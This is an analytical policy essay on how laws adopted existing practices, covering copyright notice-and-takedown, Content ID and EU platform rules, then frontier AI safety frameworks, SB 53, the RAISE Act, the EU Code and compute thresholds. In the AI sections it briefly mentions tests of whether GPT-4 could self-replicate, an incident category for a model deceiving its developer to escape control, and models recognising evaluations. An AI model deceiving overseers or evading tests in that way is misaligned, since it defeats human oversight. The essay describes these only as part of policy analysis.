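| Monday 2 March | Bob sends a notice to the host's agent | He must sign it, identify the song and its location, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. He swears under penalty of perjury only that he may act for the owner |
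| Tuesday 3 March | The host removes the song and tells Alice | It must act "expeditiously", with no fixed number of days |
| Monday 9 March | Alice sends a counter-notice, and the host forwards it to Bob | She must swear under penalty of perjury that she believes the removal was a mistake, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court |
| 23 to 27 March | The host restores the song, unless Bob has sued | It must wait 10 to 14 business days after the counter-notice |

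Alice's song is offline for at least 20 days, even if Bob's claim is baseless and he never sues. The host has good reason not to judge the claim. Section 512 protects it if it removes a lawful song in good faith, whereas leaving up an infringing one could cost it up to $150,000 if a court finds the infringement wilful. Under Whyte's ruling, a host with honest doubts could leave the material up without liability. A host can still do so under Section 512, but it gives up the safe harbour and risks liability if a court disagrees with it.

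The law changed the early practice. Providers still deleted posts and closed accounts, but now did so when a copyright owner sent a request on a standard form, and users had a formal way to reply.

### How the system runs

For several years there were few enough notices for people to handle. According to a 2006 study cited by CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, Google received only 734 notices over about three and a half years from March 2002. Karaganis and Urban, writing in 2015, said the basic model lasted for about a decade, and quoted an entrepreneur who called it "written into the DNA" of the internet sector. Copyright owners then began to hire companies whose software finds copies and sends notices automatically.

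The most detailed evidence comes from *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), which combines three studies. The first draws on surveys and interviews with more than three dozen people, including service providers, copyright owners and the companies that send notices. Many services still received few notices and had staff read them, while a few very large ones received so many that software handled most of the work. Some of these large services had added measures that Section 512 does not require, such as filters that check uploads, direct removal tools for trusted senders, and private agreements with large copyright owners.

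The second study drew on more than 108 million removal requests from six months of 2013, most of them sent to Google's web search. The researchers checked a random sample of about 1,800 by hand. In 4.2 percent of these, the targeted material plainly did not match the work named in the request. If the sample is representative, that comes to about 4.5 million mistaken requests. Another 28.4 percent raised clear questions about their validity, such as a possible fair use defence or a description too vague to identify the work.

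The third study examined requests to Google's image search, which came mainly from individuals and small businesses. It found serious questions about 70 percent of them, or about 37 percent when one prolific sender was excluded. Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)* reports that automated senders mostly had trouble identifying the works, while small senders more often had a weak claim to begin with. Better matching software would help identify works but do little about weak claims.

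The researchers could not ask a court to decide each case, so some of the requests they found questionable may have been valid. Both samples also came mostly from one company that chose to publish its notices. Still, a mismatch between the work a request names and the material it targets is hard to justify. Search engines, unlike hosts, have no duty to tell a site that they have removed a link to it, so many site owners would never have known there was a removal to contest.

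The volume has since grown greatly. In *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, Van der Sar counted 21.3 billion web addresses that copyright owners had reported to Google's search engine by 28 November 2026. From early May to that date, senders filed 11.9 million requests, or about 57,000 a day. One company working for book publishers reported almost exactly 10 million addresses a day for most of the second half of September. Google removed about 64 percent of the addresses reported since May, and a third were not in its index.

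### YouTube's Content ID

In 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion, and YouTube introduced Content ID the same year. A copyright owner gives the system a reference file, such as a song or a film. YouTube's software reduces the file to a digital fingerprint and compares it with every upload. The owner chooses in advance whether YouTube will block matching videos, track their audience, or run advertisements on them that earn the owner money.

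Section 512 did not require Content ID. YouTube won the main rulings in the Viacom case by relying on the safe harbour, and the companies settled in 2014. Content ID gave the large studios and record labels a better tool than notices, and let YouTube keep popular videos that it would otherwise have had to delete.

TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* takes its figures from YouTube's latest transparency report. The number of claims was 14 percent higher than in 2024. Only 4,454 copyright owners used Content ID, averaging about 560,000 claims each, but their claims made up more than 99 percent of all copyright actions on the site. Another 295,531 owners used the public web form for ordinary removal requests. Owners chose to make money from more than 90 percent of Content ID matches, and by the end of 2024 they had earned over $12 billion in total.

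Uploaders disputed 0.51 percent of the 2025 claims, or 12.8 million, and won 67 percent of those disputes. Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, a blog post on the first such report, in 2021, concluded that over-blocking was real. The dispute figures support a weaker conclusion, because most claims divert advertising money rather than block videos. An uploader also wins if the owner fails to answer in time, so some of the claims that uploaders defeated may have been valid.

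Content ID's low dispute rate is not good evidence of accuracy either. Uploaders appealed 9.9 percent of the removals requested through the web form, nearly twenty times the rate for Content ID. Some of the gap must come from worse requests, since YouTube judged more than 6 percent of those made through the form to be probably false claims of ownership. But people are also more likely to contest the removal of a video than the loss of a few dollars of advertising revenue, and many may not want to risk a dispute with a record label.

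A user's right to reply depends on the host. In October 2026 the company Media Nov made a copyright claim on the musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. According to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), YouTube took down the video, put a strike on Shokin's channel and rejected two appeals. Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter, and YouTube restored the video. In the worked example above, Alice would have had her song back by 27 March without a reporter's help. But a host that rejects a counter-notice loses only its protection from a lawsuit by the user, and the user has usually agreed to terms that allow removal.

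### Europe makes the filter a duty

The European Union's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 protected hosts much as Section 512 did, but it covered all illegal content, not only copyright infringement. A host was not liable for content it did not know about, provided it acted quickly once it found out. The directive did not prescribe a form of notice or a counter-notice procedure, leaving those details to national law and to the companies. It also prohibited governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post.

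Record companies complained that YouTube paid them too little because the safe harbour let it host their music without a licence. Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive changed that for services that make money by organising and promoting large amounts of user uploads. These services now infringe copyright themselves when users post protected works without permission, unless they have made their best efforts to obtain a licence and to block specific works for which the owners have supplied the necessary information. To avoid liability, they must also remove works promptly after a notice and try to prevent anyone from uploading them again.

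The directive does not mention filters, and its final text repeats the ban on general monitoring. But a service with millions of uploads can hardly recognise a particular song in advance without software. Poland challenged the article, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that it would in practice require large services to use automatic recognition tools. The court upheld the article because it has safeguards, and ruled that the tools must not block lawful uploads such as parodies.

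Article 17 in effect kept what YouTube had been doing since 2007 and required it of competitors that had not adopted it. It also changed the practice by giving users a legal right to complain and to have a person review the decision. Content ID would certainly have continued without the article, given how much money it makes for the record companies and YouTube.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act of 2022 kept the e-Commerce Directive's protection for hosts and added duties about how they handle content. National law and other EU law still define what is illegal. Many of the Act's procedures resemble ones that the large platforms already had.

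| Procedure | Earlier practice | Duty under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining removals | Short messages citing the platform's rules | A statement of reasons to the user for each restriction |
| Appeals | Facebook began to let users appeal the removal of single posts in 2018 | A free complaint system, and access to an outside dispute body |
| Trusted flaggers | YouTube gave reliable reporters special tools from 2012 | National regulators choose the flaggers, and platforms must handle their notices first |
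| Transparency reports | Google published its first in 2010 | Reports at least once a year, and twice a year for the largest services |
| Repeat offenders | A condition of the American safe harbour | Suspension of users who often post clearly illegal content, and of people who often send unfounded notices |

Writing the practice into law also changed who controls the figures. Google warns in its *EU DSA Report* that the figures it is required to publish are not necessarily comparable with those it publishes voluntarily, because the methods differ.

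The European Commission supervises services that reach at least 10 percent of the EU's population each month, and national authorities supervise the rest. The largest services must also assess the risks they create, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover or accept binding promises to change. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list of the largest services.

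The Commission issued its first fine in December 2025, of €120 million, against X (formerly Twitter). X then agreed to a plan to improve its database of advertisements and give researchers free access to public data (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, but the Commission approved it in July with some clarifications. That month the Commission also fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million, its largest penalty under the Act until then, for failing to stop sales of counterfeit and unsafe products (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026).

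A company can have a reporting procedure that users can barely find. In October 2025 the Commission objected that Meta's Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content. Users needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the reporting form, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Meta promised to reduce that to two, stop urging users to consult a lawyer first, and let people who appeal a decision explain why and attach evidence. The promises are binding, and Meta has four months to carry them out.

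Three days later the Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta had done too little about fraudulent advertisements. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the risk appeared almost unchanged in Meta's first four annual risk assessments. If the Commission is right, Meta produced the required assessment each year but did little about the advertisements. Meta can still reply, and the Commission has not made a final decision.

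### Cox v. Sony

In the United States, the Supreme Court has weakened the threat of liability behind the 1998 bargain. Music companies sued Cox, an internet access provider, after sending it more than 163,000 infringement notices. They argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online to protect its subscription revenue while disconnecting customers who did not pay. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) reports that a jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement but ordered a new decision on damages.

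The Supreme Court reversed that part on 25 March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable for contributing to infringement only if it intends the infringement, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the provider induced it or tailored its service to it. Cox had done neither, since internet access has many lawful uses. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the outcome but would have kept broader grounds for liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

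Whyte's theory in the Netcom case would probably fail this test, because he thought a provider could be liable just for knowing about an infringing post and continuing to carry it. Under the test, a company like Cox has much less need of a safe harbour and less reason to disconnect repeat infringers. Hosts are more exposed, because copyright owners can still sue a service that controls infringement and profits directly from it, and a court could treat some hosts as infringing directly.

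The ruling partly tests whether notice and takedown would last without the law. Google removed about 2.2 billion addresses from its search results between May and late November, after the decision. This is only weak evidence that the practice can survive by itself, because eight months is a short time and Google must also comply with European law.

### What codification costs smaller firms

Filters are expensive to build. YouTube has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its copyright tools, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*. A small service can license matching software, but must pay for it from much lower revenue, and products that recognise music do not necessarily recognise photographs or sheet music. If courts or regulators treat Content ID as the normal standard of care, a new competitor will have to match a system that YouTube spent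 nearly twenty years improving. Urban and colleagues warned against a single solution for all services partly for this reason, since many services receive few notices and handle them well by hand.

European lawmakers anticipated some of this. Article 17 exempts services less than three years old with annual turnover below €10 million from the duty to block works in advance, and the best efforts it requires depend on a service's size. The Digital Services Act exempts most firms with fewer than 50 staff and turnover of no more than €10 million from the rules on appeals and trusted flaggers. Its heaviest duties, and the Commission's fines, apply only to the largest services. A common set of rules may also be cheaper for a small company than a different procedure in each of 27 countries.

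The large companies' lobbying gives mixed evidence on whether they expected such rules to burden their rivals. YouTube campaigned publicly against Article 17 in 2018, which suggests it did not expect the article mainly to burden its rivals. In 2021 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg proposed that Congress protect platforms from liability only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing unlawful content, which Facebook already had. Critics saw this as an attempt to burden competitors, although Zuckerberg also suggested scaling the requirement to a platform's size.

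There are few good measurements of what small services spend on compliance, so the size of the burden is uncertain. It probably depends most on which practice the law adopts. A notice procedure needs little more than an email address and someone to read the messages, and Klemesrud could have run one from home in 1995. A filter has a high fixed cost even if it checks few uploads. The exemption in Article 17 expires after three years even if the service is still small, and the service must then argue that its size justifies doing less.

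## Frontier AI safety practices and the laws now adopting them

YouTube had run Content ID for twelve years before the EU made something like it compulsory for large services. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, have had much less time to settle their practices. They published their first safety frameworks in 2023, and since January 2026 a California law has required the largest of them to have one. The companies are still revising these frameworks while lawmakers write rules based on them.

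### What the companies did first

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, the tests its developer ran and the dangers those tests revealed. OpenAI ran most of the tests itself. Its staff and hired experts tried to get dangerous answers from the model, a practice the industry calls red-teaming.

OpenAI also let an outside group, ARC Evals (now METR), test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC Evals never had the version that OpenAI released and could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Outside testing still depends on what a developer will allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes testing under individual contracts whose terms rarely become public. These contracts let the developer influence the timing, scope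 and publication of the results.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In such a framework, a company names dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards if the tests find any. For example, if a model could substantially help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to guard it more strictly against theft and misuse, or pause if it could not. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

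These rules have had some effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run a copy of the model) and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-made images and sound, report publicly on their models, study risks to society and apply AI to large social problems. The companies said they would follow these commitments until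 regulation on the same issues came into force.

The commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were closer to Anthropic's policy. Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. It also agreed not to develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.

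### How far the companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, two researchers independently looked for answers in what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

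The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple lowest, with four, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Every company reported its model's capabilities, which also helps to sell the model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give a government agency direct access for risk assessment. Eleven of the 16 showed no evidence of protecting their model weights. The study gives the average score for weight security as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because with eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7 percent, the average cannot exceed about 21 percent.

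These scores may understate what companies do, since most of the commitments did not include publishing evidence, and publishing security measures in detail can weaken them. The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent, perhaps because the first group was already doing more of what it promised.

A second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the twelve frameworks that Seoul signatories had published. Six other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published none. The SaferAI researchers used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A topic that a framework never mentioned scored 0, and a firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

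The median was 18 percent. A company that matched its peers' best provision on each point would have scored 54 percent. Eight companies appear in both studies.

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (framework by Google DeepMind) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
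| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two studies rank the companies in much the same order. The framework scores are far lower, mainly because Stelling and colleagues used a stricter standard. They measured against an ideal that they call aspirational, while Wang and colleagues gave a point for the least evidence that seemed defensible. The scores also differ because companies do more than they commit to doing. All twelve frameworks scored below 25 percent on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk the company would accept. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

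Several frameworks also tie a company's safeguards to its competitors' behaviour. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and Anthropic's policy of May 2025 let it lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. A reasonable defence of such clauses is that a fixed threshold could penalise the most careful company. But if one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline against which the others measure themselves.

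The framework scores measure only what the frameworks say, so they can overstate or understate what a company does. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers whose models carry "systemic risk". They must test and secure those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not explain how, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) finished the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025, after nine months.

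The chapter follows the pattern of the company frameworks. Its ten commitments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, begin with a promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework. A signatory must then identify and analyse risks, judge whether they are acceptable, and base its decision to go ahead with the model on that judgment.

The Code goes beyond usual company practice in two main ways. A signatory must send a full safety report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, before putting a model on the market. It must also bring in independent evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exemptions from independent evaluation, one for a model already shown to be about as safe as an existing one and one for a developer that cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.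 The second exemption could excuse many companies while evaluators are scarce. Under the Code, each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can show compliance with the Act by other means. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

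The Code, which drew on company practice, is now shaping that practice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model document for developers, draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter, and secondarily on the common elements of existing company policies and the Californian law.

### California and New York

California's first bill went well beyond what companies were doing. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to assess their risks and be able to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and appointed a working group, which published its report in June 2025. The next bill, SB 53, deals mainly with transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

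SB 53 openly codifies an existing practice. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) includes a finding that the major developers already voluntarily write, use and publish safety frameworks, and that they have made this an "industry best practice". The legislature added that not all developers report enough.

The law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe how the company sets its thresholds, uses outside assessors and protects its weights. If the company changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and explain how far outsiders took part. It can do this in a system card, a format companies were already using.

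The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these documents and calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". To meet objections, the bill's sponsors had removed annual independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. They had also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or asked for amendments.

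Incident reporting was the least developed company practice, so California's rule on it is the most novel part of the law. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, for example, does not count if nobody is hurt. The only category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

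New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amended Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

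Much of the new text in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's almost word for word, including the finding about best practice. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires them to describe their frameworks "in detail". BillTrack50 (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The most important difference is probably the regulator. New York's is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can issue its own rules, while California's agencies can mostly only recommend changes to the legislature.

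### Six practices and what the laws did with them

The table covers the EU Code, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

| Practice | First use | Law that adopted it | What the law added | What it left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | EU Code, SB 53, RAISE | A duty to follow and update it; in the states, fines for breaking it | Nearly all of the content |
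| Self-chosen risk thresholds | Anthropic, September 2023 | EU Code, SB 53, RAISE | A published account of how the company sets them; in the EU, criteria for acceptable risk | Where to set them |
| Developer-run tests | Routine by GPT-4's release, March 2023 | EU Code, SB 53, RAISE | Published summaries; in the EU, a report to the AI Office | In the states, which tests to run |
| Outside evaluation | ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4, published March 2023 | EU Code; disclosure only in SB 53 and RAISE | In the EU, a requirement with two exemptions | In the states, whether to allow it |
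| Incident reporting | No common practice; the 2023 commitments covered sharing information | AI Act and EU Code, SB 53, RAISE | Legal deadlines and an official recipient | The first judgement on whether an event counts |
| Compute threshold | US executive order, October 2023 | AI Act, SB 53, RAISE | Legal duties above a fixed number | Counting its own operations |

The two states *kept* the framework, the system card and the companies' own thresholds, but *altered* them by attaching penalties to false statements and broken promises. The EU Code *altered* outside evaluation more, by making it a normal requirement for signatories. Neither the Code nor the state laws *replaced* any of the companies' main practices.

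System cards would very probably have lasted without these laws, because customers and researchers want them. The frameworks would probably have lasted too, at least in name. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, before any American law required it. The laws matter more to companies that do business where they apply and that broke their Seoul promise or never made it. They also make it harder for a company to drop its framework.

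Codifying the tests is also risky. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. They also report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. The state laws do not prescribe any test, so they can neither entrench a bad one nor require a better one.

### Where to draw the compute line

Only one of the six practices, the compute threshold, came from governments. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. The figure was meant as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce set a better one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New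 York put the same number into law.

The EU's figure is 10^25, a tenth as high. The EU presumes that a model above this level carries systemic risk, but the developer can contest that. The Decoder, a news site, noted that GPT-4 was thought to have passed the level already.

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers used in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If training uses 40 percent of that capacity, 20,000 chips would perform about 8 × 10^18 operations a second. They would reach 10^25 operations in about two weeks and 10^26 in about 145 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the longer run would cost about $139 million.

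That price keeps falling. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million by 2029. At a steady rate of decline, the cost would have dropped below $100 million during 2025. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training exceeded 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million, so more and more large models would have fallen outside the bill as computing got cheaper. New York's original bill had the same double test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

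SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no cost test and use revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. Three hypothetical models illustrate the difference.

| Model and developer | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU AI Act | SB 53 and amended RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 operations, $50 million; revenue $5 billion | Not covered | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $60 million; revenue $50 million | Not covered | Presumed systemic risk | Basic transparency report and incident reports |
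| 2 × 10^26 operations, $200 million; revenue $5 billion | Covered | Presumed systemic risk | All duties, including the framework |

The first row shows the main weakness of the higher threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of early 2025, was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, at a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, but a year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold.

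Training compute has also become a less informative measure for regulators. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly improve models after initial training, partly by letting them use more computing power to answer. SB 53 counts later training towards a model's compute total, but not the computing power used when answering.

The case for a compute threshold is that a company can estimate the number before training, when it does not yet know what the model will be able to do, and that the number is fairly easy to check. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Under the law, it should favour definitions that companies can apply early and outsiders can verify, so the next definition will probably use compute too. The EU can adjust its figure more easily, because the AI Act lets the Commission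 change it without new legislation.

### How companies have rewritten their frameworks

Stelling and colleagues compared two frameworks before and after revision. In its draft of February 2025, xAI promised that outside teams would test its safeguards. In the final version, published in August, it said only that it "may" share material with such teams. xAI also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattack skills.

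Google DeepMind issued the third version of its framework in September 2025. The second version had defined one threshold for automated AI research partly as doubling the pace of progress seen from 2020 to 2024. The third referred only to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". It also let the company consider how little risk a model would add to what competitors had already released. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes.

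Both revisions came after the EU published its Code but before SB 53 became law, so California's rule on explaining changes did not yet apply. The revisions may reflect lessons learned as well as weakened commitments. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, was the only one of the twelve to cover harmful manipulation along with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its existing Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Stelling and colleagues found the older policy more comprehensive. The law fines a company for breaking its own framework, so Anthropic's legal exposure probably comes mainly from the compliance framework, although no court has decided what counts as a violation.

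In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version removed the best-known promise in any company's framework, which was to pause unilaterally if Anthropic could not provide adequate safeguards. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the other two companies' silence. SB 53 requires companies to give reasons for changing a framework, but it does not limit what they can change.

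The fines, up to $1 million per violation, also give companies a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment such as "we may consider" is harder to break than a strict rule. Prodigy faced a similar problem in 1995, when it lost in court partly because it had told the public that it controlled its message boards. The fines are small for companies this size, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue per violation, so damage to their reputation is probably the stronger deterrent.

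### The bills before Congress

No federal law yet requires a safety framework. In December 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer compared three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, a power SB 53 does not grant. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, is the closest to the state laws because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would replace the central practice of every framework, in which the company itself decides whether a model is safe enough. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies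 and make developers liable when their models harm third parties by acting in unintended ways. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A more drastic bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Bills not passed by early January 2027 lapse with the current Congress, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

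### OpenAI's perplexity measure

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's report, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure.

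Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The tester notes the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose the four correct words had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. Their product is 1/128, and the fourth root of 128 is about 3.4, compared with a score of 1 for a perfect predictor. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely words.

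A limit based on perplexity could catch some improvements that a compute threshold would miss. A company with a more efficient training method could build a stronger model without using more operations, but if the gain came from better prediction, the model's perplexity would be lower.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. This can make it much better at writing software, for instance, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company at the agreed perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models this way without exceeding it. Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's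 perplexity figures and offered to collaborate.

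## What the cases have in common, and what they predict for AI safety practices

The seven historical cases come from four industries. The table gives each one's answers to the four questions set out earlier.

| Case | Early practice | What the law did | Would it have lasted anyway? | Revised since? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British track gauge, 1846 | 4 feet 8½ inches on most lines, 7 feet on the Great Western's | *Kept* both | The narrow gauge, almost certainly; the broad gauge died out despite its exemption | Width unchanged |
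| US couplers and brakes, 1893 | Link-and-pin couplers and hand brakes on freight cars | *Replaced* both; *kept* the coupler a trade association had recommended | For some years, on some railroads | Brake rules tightened from 1903; drawbar heights almost unchanged |
| First US car standards, 1967 | Manufacturers alone decided how safe a car should be | *Replaced* that freedom; *kept* most of the equipment | Most of the equipment, yes | Cars with air bags exempt from the steering-column test; seat strength unchanged |
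| Later US car rules, 2007 to 2024 | Stability control, side air bags and automatic braking that companies already fitted or had promised | *Kept* the first; *altered* the other two | Probably, with slower adoption | Regulator proposes to delay the braking rule |
| US radio, 1927 | Licences on request; powerful stations on the best frequencies | *Replaced* licences on request; *kept* the powerful stations in place | The powerful stations, yes | Auctions for new commercial stations from 1997, but not for existing ones |
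| Section 230, 1996 | Online services wrote their own rules and answered complaints as they liked | *Kept* | Their own rules, yes; ignoring complaints, probably not | One exception in 2018; a separate removal duty for intimate images in 2025 |
| Copyright takedown, from 1998 | Providers handled complaints case by case; YouTube later added a filter | *Altered* complaint handling; the EU *kept* the filter and made it compulsory | Yes, in some form | New EU duties in 2019 and 2022; a 2026 US ruling weakened the threat of liability |

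In most rows, at least part of the practice would have survived without the law. The law mattered more afterwards, because anyone who wanted to change the practice then had to persuade a legislature or an agency. But three of the laws also replaced an established practice, so a good explanation has to cover why laws fix some practices in place and replace others. There are four main candidate explanations.

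### Compatibility and sunk investment

A company can't easily change equipment that has to match other companies' equipment, especially once everyone has paid for it. This explains the British gauge well, since the commissioners declined to look for the best width once so much track existed. It also explains some of the caution in radio, where the commission worried about listeners' existing sets.

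It explains much less about cars and websites. A car's seats do not have to fit other cars, and manufacturers redesign their models regularly, yet the 1967 seat-strength figure still applies. A website's operator can change how it handles complaints overnight.

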